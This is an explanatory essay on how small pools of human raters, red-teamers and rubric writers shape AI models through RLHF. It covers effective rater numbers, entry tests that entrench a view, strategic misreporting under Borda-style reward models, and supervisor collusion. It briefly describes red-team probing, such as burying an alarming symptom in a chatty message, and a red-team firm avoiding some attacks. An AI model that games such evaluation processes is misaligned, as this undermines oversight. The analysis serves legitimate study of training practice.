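# Capture and entrenchment in small pools of AI raters, red-teamers and rule-writers

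## Where human judgment enters AI training, and what can go wrong with a small group

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable but doesn't give it a settled way of answering people. Developers add that later, using the judgment of people who compare the model's answers, try to provoke bad ones, write criteria for good ones and draft general rules of conduct.

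The people whose judgments shape an AI model are far fewer than the people who read its answers. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, and a network of more than 260 physicians helps define a good reply. A rater is a person who labels, compares or scores material, and a pool is the group of people who do one kind of judging work for a developer over a given period. If a pool is small and its members stay the same, their quirks can reach a very large audience.

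A healthy man of 58 might ask a chatbot whether he should have a PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer. Testing can catch a dangerous tumour early, but it can also lead to surgery for a tumour that would never have troubled him, and the surgery can leave him incontinent or impotent. Doctors who have read the same trials give different advice because they weigh those outcomes differently. The chatbot's answer depends on human judgment at four points in its training.

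### Preference labels

Suppose the chatbot drafts two answers. One tells the man to book the test, while the other sets out the benefits and harms and suggests he talk to his doctor. A rater picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how developers use these labels. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer merges their verdicts. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, which can score any answer, and adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

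The rater saw one pair of answers, but the reward model scores vast numbers of them, most on questions that no rater read. If the raters liked the answer that urged testing, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that urge testing in general, and the chatbot may start to urge heart scans as well.

Disagreement among raters also tends to disappear during training. In the most common design, the gap between two answers' scores represents the share of raters who would choose the higher-scoring one. If the scores are *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted share for A is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so a gap of about 0.85 corresponds to 70 per cent. But training rewards the chatbot for giving the higher-scoring answer, not for giving it 70 per cent of the time, so the view of the other 30 per cent can almost disappear from what users read.

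Merging the labels can erase that view even earlier. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that major public preference datasets carry either one rater's label or a single merged label. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples, and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

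Routine quality control can also change the verdict, though few developers would think of filtering out inconsistent raters as a decision about values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

### Red-team attacks

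Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A red-teamer might pose as the 58-year-old and mention, halfway through a chatty message, that he has seen blood in his urine. If the model still treats this as routine screening, the developer can keep the conversation, attach a better reply and train on the pair, so that one tester's idea affects every copy of the model.

A tester's blind spot can leave a fault in the model. A team of cancer specialists will think of many ways to make a model miss a cancer, but may never try to make it frighten a healthy man into an operation. If they don't, the developer will have no examples with which to train that fault away. Attacks can also be reused after the test that produced them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that HealthBench, OpenAI's public collection of health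 conversations for testing models, drew partly on human adversarial testing.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring answers to a prompt. Each criterion names something to assess, such as correctness or safety (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). For the PSA question, one criterion might reward any mention of unnecessary treatment and another penalise a flat instruction to get tested. A second language model, the LLM judge, then checks the answer against each criterion, so the physician who wrote the criteria doesn't have to see the answer.

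*ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 criteria each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, made 41,180 checks. Of these, 6,152 used criteria that HealthBench shares across many conversations. HealthBench has only 34 such criteria, so each one in use was applied at least 180 times on average. A physician who contributed to one of them for OpenAI has, in effect, graded a competitor's product many times.

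The judge reproduces the physicians' views imperfectly. On a sample of answers that physicians had graded, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall arises because the physicians disagreed with one another, so no judge could have agreed with all of them. The choice of judge also affects training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics with each of five LLM judges, and changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the results.

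In that experiment the rubric scores served as the reward in training. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a similar set-up, except that software wrote the training rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench prompts, and the experts' rubrics were used to measure success on 500 others. OpenAI reports that its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics, which it describes as tools of measurement. It does not say how far the rubrics also serve as rewards. Even when rubrics are used only for measurement, a developer that chooses between two versions of a model by rubric score gives the people who wrote the rubric a say in what the 58-year-old reads.

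### The model specification

The model specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave, sits above all this. Anthropic calls Claude's a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to offer balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Both passages bear on the PSA question, and they support different answers if the man's own doctor has given firm advice.

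Anthropic has Claude use the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the company can train later models on the results. One sentence by a drafter can therefore influence a great many training examples. Askell and colleagues write that because so many people send similar messages, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

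The number of people who write an AI model's rules varies by company. *Claude's Constitution* names two lead authors among many contributors. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a broader process for the company's equivalent document: dozens of people have written text, all staff are invited to propose changes, and people from several departments give approval. Most of these people still work for one company, and there is disagreement about who should write such rules.

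### Five faults

The first fault is an **unrepresentative pool**. A developer might hire twelve urologists to rate answers about PSA tests because they replied first, and these twelve might favour testing more than doctors in general do. Each would have a rater offset, a stable amount by which that rater's judgments differ from the average of the population the pool is meant to represent. Offsets in different directions tend to cancel out, but these lean towards testing, so collecting more labels from the same twelve people would not remove the bias.

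Whether a pool of raters is suitable depends on what it is meant to represent. Coyne distinguishes three jobs that raters may have. They may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about facts or about a community's views, or exercise authority as a representative sample of the public. Raters who think like the company's staff are well suited to the first job but badly suited to the third. Developers often don't say which job they have in mind, so nobody can tell whether relying on the twelve urologists is a strength or a weakness.

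**Drift** occurs when the standard that a rater or pool applies changes over time without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the twelve began with the same spread of views as other doctors. A year later, under the same instructions, they reward longer warnings about surgery than in their first month. Fatigue, a few memorable cases or the habit of agreeing with one another could cause this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes another mechanism, which doesn't require bad faith: shared working conditions can shift what all the raters notice and reward. Their errors are then correlated, so twelve people give the statistical reliability of fewer than twelve. If those conditions change during the year, the standard can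 change with them.

**Entrenchment** occurs when a group keeps its influence because it controls entry, rules or precedent. Here the first urologists write the model answers that the developer uses to test every later applicant. Applicants who are wary of the PSA test are rejected, so the founders' view persists after the founders leave. OpenAI used a similar screen when it built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Coyne recounts that OpenAI's researchers screened prospective raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent agreement. OpenAI stated that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, so the screen suited its purpose. In a pool meant to represent doctors at large, the same screen would entrench whoever set the test.

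**Capture** means steering a judging body towards somebody's interests and against the body's stated purpose. It comes from inside if, say, four of the twelve raters own screening clinics, volunteer to settle disputed labels, and use the position to mark down every answer that mentions unnecessary surgery. It comes from outside if a maker of test kits pays the raters consulting fees, or if the developer sells advertising to a chain of clinics and quietly tells the raters to prefer answers that send men there. An employer can capture a pool only if the pool's stated purpose was something other than serving the employer. Askell and colleagues state openly that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints or reputation. Serving a declared interest is not capture, though one may dislike it. A closer case is what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering",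 where a developer advertises its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the answers.

A pool can have the first fault, being unrepresentative, without having the others. Twelve urologists, for example, might favour testing when they join and just as much a year later, never choose a colleague, and gain nothing from the result. Much of the evidence on AI raters compares groups at a single moment. Such comparisons can show that a different group would have produced different labels, but not that a group has changed or that anyone has taken it over.

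### Two borrowed ideas, and how well they fit

The idea of capture comes from the study of government. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them and turn it to their own benefit. For instance, a trade may want the state to license its members because licences keep competitors out. A few firms each stand to gain a lot, while the loss is spread so thinly across many customers that they seldom organise to resist.

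In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even organisations founded on democratic principles end up ruled by a few people. A large body cannot decide everything in common, so it delegates. The people it delegates to gain skill, information and control of the organisation's machinery, and they use these to entrench themselves in their posts. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy", and researchers have since tested it on online communities.

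Michels's argument fits volunteer moderators on many online platforms fairly well. They often write the local rules, choose their own colleagues and stay for years, and a platform that removes them loses free labour.

Paid raters are in nearly the opposite position, because their work is too insecure for them to become an oligarchy. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reported that contractors had been removed from ChatGPT projects for using AI tools in their evaluations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists loss of access to work and lack of control over it among the conditions of data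 workers in the United States. An entire workforce can also lose its work when a firm closes. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, described the winding down of a labelling firm that had served both companies.

Two parts of Michels's account still apply to AI training. First, a rater's labels remain after the rater is dismissed, and a rubric can still be used to grade answers long after its author's contract has ended. Second, the people who write the instructions, set the qualifying tests, settle hard cases and draft the specification do control entry and rules, so if there is an oligarchy, it is among them.

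Stigler's argument also needs adjusting, because an outside firm would gain little by bribing one anonymous rater among thousands. A contractor that supplies the whole pool, or a dozen specialists who write every criterion on prostate cancer, would be a much better target. Job insecurity keeps ordinary raters from entrenching themselves, but it also makes it hard for them to refuse an employer who wants a particular answer.

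### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Researchers can use theory to estimate how much error to expect when few people supply the judgments, given assumptions about how independent those people are. Developers' records, where they exist, can show how many raters there were and who they were. Comparisons between groups of raters test whether a pool is unrepresentative. Detecting drift requires observing the same group at different times, which laboratory experiments on stable groups do, though usually over hours rather than years. Online moderation logs span years and can reveal entrenchment, but they cover volunteers whose positions are much more secure than a contractor's. Capture is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence of an interest, a means of influence and a changed result. Case reports on rule-writing sometimes provide all three, but only for one case at a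 time, while trials of public input test whether a wider group would have written different rules. Trials of rotation and audit in other fields can show whether replacing or checking the judges changed decisions there. How far those results apply to AI training depends on how closely the judges resemble AI raters.

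## What theory predicts when a few people supply the judgments

Even if a developer picks its raters at random from the doctors it wants to represent, and all of them judge honestly, their combined judgments can differ noticeably from what doctors in general think, because a small random sample rarely matches the population it came from. The likely size of this gap depends far more on the number of raters than on the number of labels.

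### More labels or more people

Say that *k* raters give *m* labels each, and that each label scores how strongly an answer should urge a PSA test. Every rater has an offset. Each label also contains some noise, since the same doctor might score the same answer differently on another day. The pool's average then strays from the population's average with a variance of

(variance of rater offsets)/*k* + (variance of label noise)/(*km*).

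Extra labels from the same people average out the noise. Only extra people average out the offsets.

Suppose the offsets have a variance of 0.25, so that a typical rater sits about half a point from the average doctor, and the noise has a variance of 1. If twenty raters give 1,000 labels each, the average of their labels has a standard error (the square root of its variance) of about 0.112 points. If the developer pays the same twenty for ten times as many labels, the standard error is still about 0.112. If it spreads the original 20,000 labels over 200 raters instead, the standard error falls to about 0.036.

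If doctors as a whole lean slightly, by 0.05 points, against urging the test, a pool of 20 would lean in favor of it about one time in three, and a pool of 200 about one time in twelve. An analyst who treated the 20,000 labels as independent opinions would miss this problem, because they would calculate a standard error of 0.008, which is fourteen times too small for the pool of 20.

Raters seldom do equal amounts of work (the next section has figures for real pools). The effective number of raters is the number of equally active, independent raters who would give the same reliability as the actual pool. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the labels. If 20 people in a pool of 300 split 80 per cent of the work equally and the other 280 split the rest equally, the effective number is about 31, only about 11 more than if the 20 had worked alone.

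Shared training can greatly reduce the effective number of raters. If a trainer tells every new rater the same story about a missed cancer, their offsets may all shift a little in the same direction. If *r* is the correlation between any two raters' offsets, the effective number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Even with *r* = 0.1, 20 raters count as about 7 and 200 count as fewer than 10, and hiring more cannot raise the figure above 10.

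| Illustrative pool | Labels | Effective number of raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent raters | 20,000 | 20 | 0.112 |
| The same 20 raters | 200,000 | 20 | 0.112 |
| 200 independent raters | 20,000 | 200 | 0.036 |
| 300 raters, 20 of whom do 80% of the work | 20,000 | 31 | 0.090 |
| 200 raters with correlated offsets (*r* = 0.1) | 20,000 | 9.6 | 0.162 |

On these assumptions, 200 raters who share a trainer are a less reliable guide to what doctors think than 20 who don't.

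The arithmetic also applies within each subject. A panel of several hundred physicians may be ample for general medicine, but if five of them write everything on prostate cancer, *k* is 5 for a question about PSA tests.

### How an entry test preserves a lean

Random recruitment would at least correct itself over time, because each new set of raters would bring a new sample of opinions. Testing recruits for factual knowledge or diligence need not interfere with this correction, but testing them for agreement with the existing raters, as the founding urologists did, does. Another illustrative calculation shows how much.

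Put doctors' views about PSA testing on a scale where the population has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The current raters favour testing, with a mean of 0.8. The developer admits only applicants within 0.5 of that mean, so anyone between 0.3 and 1.3 gets in, which is about 29 per cent of doctors. The mean of those who pass is

(φ(0.3) − φ(1.3)) / (Φ(1.3) − Φ(0.3)) ≈ 0.210/0.285 ≈ 0.74,

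where φ is the height of the normal curve at a point and Φ is the area to its left. By the time every one of the original raters has left, the pool has moved from 0.8 to 0.74. Open recruitment would have brought it back to 0.

The mean moves slightly because the curve has somewhat more people near 0.3 than near 1.3. If the developer keeps the founders' test permanently, the pool's mean stays at 0.74. If each generation writes a new test around its own views, the mean falls to about 0.68 after the second complete turnover and is still about 0.41 after the eighth. Making the test more tolerant by doubling the permitted distance to 1 lowers the first replacement pool's mean only to 0.57.

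The screened raters would also agree with one another far more than randomly chosen doctors would, because their views have a standard deviation of about 0.28, against 1 among doctors at large. A manager who saw this agreement in a quality report could easily take it as proof that the raters had understood the task. Replacing the raters every year would achieve very little if all the replacements had to pass the same test.

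### What a reward model does with disagreement

The calculations so far average people's scores, but RLHF usually works from choices between pairs of answers, and the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Besides the rater's identity, this can include the date, if raters' preferences change with the day or month, and the instructions, if one group judged helpfulness and another judged safety.

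A reward model has to give each answer a single score, so it must combine the hidden contexts somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks the answers by their Borda count. The Borda count of an answer *a* is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(*a*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ *p*(*a*, *b*),

where *A* is the set of possible answers, the sum runs over every answer *b* in it, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b*. The name comes from an election method in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

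Counting wins in this way ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college and gets its feedback mostly from well-off customers. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To add some numbers, suppose that 80 per cent of students lose 1 unit of benefit from the extra reading and 20 per cent gain 20 units from learning about the grant. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but it loses four comparisons out of five.

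The same paper proves that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. Ignoring the intensity of preferences is arguably sometimes good, because it limits the influence of fanatics, and the paper acknowledges that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer should not describe the result as what would benefit people most.

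Hidden context does leave traces in a reward model's scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that produce a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one, and tested them on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With one version of the method, the answers' text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both, although the training data did not indicate that there were two sets of instructions.

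This method works only when raters disagree, which limits its use for small pools. If the doctors who worry about unnecessary surgery failed the entry test, the data won't include their view, and the remaining raters' agreement will make the dataset look clean.

### Raters who misstate their preferences

A Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers to the PSA question: A urges the test, B sets out its benefits and harms, and C is useless. Seven of the twelve urologists rank them B, A, C, and the other five rank them A, B, C. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins by 19 points to 17. If the five falsely rank C above B, B falls to 14 points while A stays on 17, so A wins even though seven of the twelve prefer B to A.

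*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a better training method could remove raters' temptation to misreport their preferences. In its model, an answer has measurable features, such as how strongly it urges testing, and each rater gives each feature a positive or negative weight. An answer's value to a rater is the weighted sum of its features. Each of *k* raters labels a fixed set of pairs of answers, and may label them as if their weights were different. The raters care about how the finished model behaves. The developer wants the behaviour that gives the raters the highest average value, on the assumption that they represent the population.

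A training method is strategyproof if honest labelling is always at least as good for a rater as any dishonest alternative, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine two existing methods designed for raters with diverse preferences and find that neither is strategyproof. One of them estimates the weight each rater gives each feature, then picks the behaviour with the highest total value across raters. In the paper's simplest example, rater 1 cares only about feature 1 and rater 2 only about feature 2. The first answer contains half a unit of each feature, and the second contains three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters are honest, the method picks the first answer, which has a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for the second. If rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2, the first answer's total falls to 0.5 and the method picks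 the second. Rater 1's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

The damage can be much worse. In a second example, one answer has a lot of a feature that no rater cares about and a little of something rater 1 likes. By pretending to care strongly about the irrelevant feature, rater 1 gains that little bit, while the other raters lose almost everything they valued. Similarly, a urologist might get a sentence in favor of testing into every answer by pretending to have a strong preference for bullet points.

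This example is a worst case because the honest raters have weak preferences, which together are only as strong as the one preference that rater 1 is allowed to fake. A single liar among two hundred people with firm views would do much less harm. The example is more plausible in a pool of five raters who are each fairly indifferent.

### The price of making lies useless

A strategyproof method removes the incentive to misreport altogether, but it can lose much of the benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any such method will, in the worst case, deliver at most 1/*k* of the benefit of the best behaviour, or one twelfth with twelve raters.

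The proof treats RLHF as an election in which each possible answer is a candidate and each rater is a voter. Each voter gives a value of 1 to a favourite, very slightly less than 1 to a second choice, and almost nothing to the rest. Any strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s shows that such a rule must either always follow one fixed voter's preferences or only ever elect one of two fixed candidates.

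Both kinds of method can choose very badly. A method that always follows rater 1's preference will pick answer A over answer B even if rater 1 only slightly prefers A, while everybody else loves B and gets nothing from A. The total value is then 1, when B would have given nearly *k*. A method that always chooses between the same two answers fails if nobody wants either of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem, because a related theorem of Gibbard's covers lotteries and the bound still holds.

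Avoiding the bound requires an assumption about the world that rules out the bad cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. Their method estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from that rater's own labels. For each feature it takes the median weight across raters instead of the average, then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

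Suppose five raters give "urges testing" weights of −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average is −0.08 and the median is −0.2, so under either rule the chatbot does not urge testing. If the rater who most favors testing falsely reports 5 instead of 0.5, the average rises to 0.82 and the chatbot urges everyone to test, but the median stays at −0.2. This rater could move the median only by reporting a weight below −0.2, which would lower it, the opposite of what the rater wants. Since the model can adjust each feature separately, the same reasoning holds for all of them.

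This makes lying pointless if the reported weights are known exactly. Weights estimated from real labels contain errors, and an error can flip the sign of a weight near zero, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater labels more pairs, provided those pairs cover the range of things the model might do.

The shortfall from the best possible behaviour is roughly √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of labels per rater. This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the labelled pairs cover the best behaviour. As with the simple sampling formula, if a developer keeps the same twelve raters (*k* = 12) and buys more labels from them, *k*√(*d*/*n*) shrinks toward zero but √(*d*/*k*) stays the same.

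The assumptions are hard to meet. Features of an answer constrain one another, so a 150-word reply that explains every harm of surgery has little room left to urge anything. The proof also assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join, which is true when opinion is spread evenly around the average but false when it is lopsided. In the Pell Grant numbers above, the average weight is +3.2 and the median is −1, and asking more students would not change either.

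The median also doesn't help if the pool was skewed to begin with. It protects the majority of raters from exaggeration by the rest, so in a pool of twelve, seven like-minded people control it while labeling honestly. The definition of strategyproofness also covers only one rater changing their labels while the others keep theirs the same, so it doesn't cover four clinic owners who agree on how to label.

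### When ordinary RLHF comes close to an honest vote

A more encouraging result concerns ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without identifying the raters. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that people value answers by weighted features, and that users ask the same mix of questions that raters judged. They prove that the trained model then has the same overall effect on each person's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks a rater with probability proportional to their share of the labels on that question, and gives the answer that rater chooses.

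If honest raters always pick the answer they prefer, a rater can lie only by picking the other one. That lie changes the outcome only when the lottery draws the liar's name, and then it produces the answer the liar likes less. So RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule when raters can misstate the direction of a preference but not its strength. Economists call the rule a random dictatorship if each rater has the same share of the labels on every question.

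If 20 people in a pool of 300 do 80 per cent of the work, the model behaves as though someone from that group of 20 decided four out of every five questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that RLHF already weights people's judgments implicitly, through who enters the labelling pool.

Real raters can misstate the strength of their preferences because their choices vary. A doctor who slightly prefers the balanced answer might choose it 60 per cent of the time, which training treats as a mild preference. The doctor can gain influence by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels vary like this, exaggerating always benefits the rater, and exaggerating further always benefits them slightly more. The size of the benefit depends on the size of the pool. In the lottery, the doctor's switch to always choosing the balanced answer raises that answer's chance by about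 3 percentage points if there are twelve equally active raters, and by 0.2 points if there are two hundred.

The paper also gives an upper bound on how far RLHF can depart from the honest lottery. The bound shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive about the questions they find closest. The guarantee is therefore stronger on clear-cut matters and weakest on the PSA question, where well-informed doctors are often torn.

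The five urologists lied only about direction and still got their way, which seems to contradict this result. The difference lies in how the developer uses the reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a chatbot that keeps facing the same kinds of pairs the raters saw and sometimes gives the less popular answer. A rater who pretends to prefer the useless answer C to B ends up worse off, because the chatbot will sometimes have to choose between those two and will give C more often. If the developer instead trains the chatbot to give only the highest-scoring answer, C never appears and the lie does the rater no harm. Since developers do train chatbots to raise their scores, the urologists' trick is a more serious worry than the lottery result might suggest.

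The honest lottery can also achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, for instance when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In each, the lottery lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, so they are weak evidence about a panel of twelve.

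In the lottery, honest answers are a rater's best strategy only if the rater's weight doesn't depend on those answers. This matters for entry tests, because a developer breaks the condition when it gives more work to raters who agree with its reference answers. A rater who wants to keep the job, or to gain influence over the model, then has a reason to copy the reference answers.

### Side deals between the checker and the checked

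Developers and their contractors usually have somebody check the raters' work, and the checker may have reasons to overlook bad work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that led to a journal article in 1986, contains the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor can see things about the work that the principal can't. In a labelling project, these might be the developer, the raters and a reviewer employed by the contractor.

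If the principal can see every payment, it can simply pay the supervisor a flat wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and base the agent's pay on the supervisor's reports. This can fail when the agent is able to reward the supervisor in secret. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If fault reports reduce the worker's pay, the engineer and the worker are jointly better off reporting few faults and sharing the money. The principal then learns nothing from the engineer's reports and would do as well without an engineer.

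That extreme conclusion holds only if the principal has no other evidence. If the principal can later observe something related to quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to it, and supervision becomes useful again. A developer could do this with back-checks, in which an independent person judges a sample of the same answers.

The hidden reward is seldom cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole draws on studies of French workplaces in which foremen covered for their workers and got less trouble from them in return. He also notes that defence contractors gave jobs to officials who had dealt with them. Similarly, a reviewer of AI labels might approve hasty work from raters who never complain about the reviewer. The developer would struggle to prove that they had a bargain, and they may never have stated one.

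No court will enforce such a bargain, so both sides must expect to gain from keeping it, which is more likely in a long relationship. Suppose the raters' goodwill is worth 1 unit a month to the reviewer, and exposing their hasty work would earn a single bonus worth 5 but end the goodwill. If the chance that they will still be working together next month is always *p*, the future goodwill is worth *p*/(1 − *p*). The reviewer takes the bonus when *p* is 0.5, because the future goodwill is then worth only 1, but keeps quiet when *p* is 0.9 and it is worth 9.

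Tirole concludes that organisations may want to keep such relationships short, for example by moving supervisors between groups or hiring outside consultants. Other economists had stressed the advantages of long relationships, which give people time to learn about one another and make them less likely to exploit a partner. A reviewer who has read a rater's work for two years may spot an unusual lapse that a newcomer would miss, but may also find it harder to report.

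Tirole doubts that a long relationship between the supervisor and the principal could offset the one between the supervisor and the agent. The agent knows what the supervisor saw and can tell at once whether the supervisor has kept their bargain, while the principal might need years of results to work out whether the supervisor had been loyal.

The same model fits outside red-teamers, with the AI developer as the agent, the red-team firm as the supervisor, and the public or a regulator as the principal. The hidden reward could simply be the next contract. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the possibility that the agent may pay the supervisor to stop monitoring, instead of paying for a false report afterwards. A red-team firm that never tries a certain kind of attack has no findings about it to conceal, so its report can be entirely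 true. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can safely ignore this second type of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Finding a new weakness in an AI model can take weeks of skilled work, so a developer's customers shouldn't count on that exception.

In theory, rotation may not break up a side deal. In the simplest version of the theory, a known leaving date prevents the deal, because nobody has a reason to keep it on the last day, so nobody expects it to hold the day before, and so on back to the start. But Tirole cites later work showing that cooperation can survive in a relationship of limited length if each side is uncertain about the other. Trials in other fields, described later, test whether rotation works in practice.

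In Tirole's example of successful rotation, France's elite corps of civil servants could resist pressure from the organisations they worked with because they moved between posts and had secure jobs and wages. AI raters lack that security. Moving contract raters from project to project would loosen their ties with particular reviewers, but they would still depend on the agency that decides who gets the next project.

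## Records of who does the labelling and red-teaming

Calculating an effective number of raters requires knowing how much work each person did, and developers rarely publish that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers on their early chatbots, now obsolete, are still the fullest accounts of how a commercial developer picks its raters and divides the work among them. Two research teams have since published details of much larger pools.

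### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To train the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the contractors produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million preference labels. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

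The effective number of raters was therefore at most 40, and lower if some contractors did more of the work than others. The paper does not report how much each contractor did.

OpenAI's entry test also required applicants to agree with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, with the same soft cut-off of 75 per cent as for the rankings described earlier, and to write good answers to delicate prompts. The researchers also asked which topics and cultural groups applicants felt able to judge. This was a substitute for choosing people by demographic group, which the company said it could not legally do.

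The contractors OpenAI screened with a test of agreement agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. In theory, the screened group should have agreed more often. But OpenAI used a soft cut-off, which is much weaker than the strict test in the earlier calculation, and the two groups may have judged answers of different difficulty. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that every entry test narrows a pool.

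### Anthropic's twenty busiest raters

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with Anthropic's model, which offered two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply, or the more harmful one when they were attacking the model. Most of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

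About 20 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the data, so the effective number of raters was at most about 31 by the earlier formula.

Anthropic reviewed its most prolific workers and kept a list of "select" ones, who regularly received high-priority tasks. This group grew to around 30 people, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the group's comparisons in a given week, which puts the group's effective number at no more than about 22. Bai and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to pay. Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task, so they had a reason to work fast, while Upwork freelancers were paid by the hour.

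Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking their writing, not by how often they agreed with its staff. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of the model's replies. When they later measured agreement between themselves and the workers, it was only about 63 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Choosing workers who write well avoids an entry test that favours people like those already in the pool, but it may introduce a bias of its own. In an anonymous survey, 5 of 28 select workers had no college degree, compared with 40 of 115 general workers, though with so few replies the gap could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also limited its Mechanical Turk recruitment to the United States because international recruits' work had seemed worse in spot-checks. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they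 did not study this systematically.

Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light quality control. But the crowd had only 31 members, and they weren't fully independent, because Anthropic's staff talked to the select workers every day on Slack and discussed difficult cases with all of them. If those discussions produced a correlation of just 0.1 between the workers' offsets, the 31 raters would count as about 8 independent ones.

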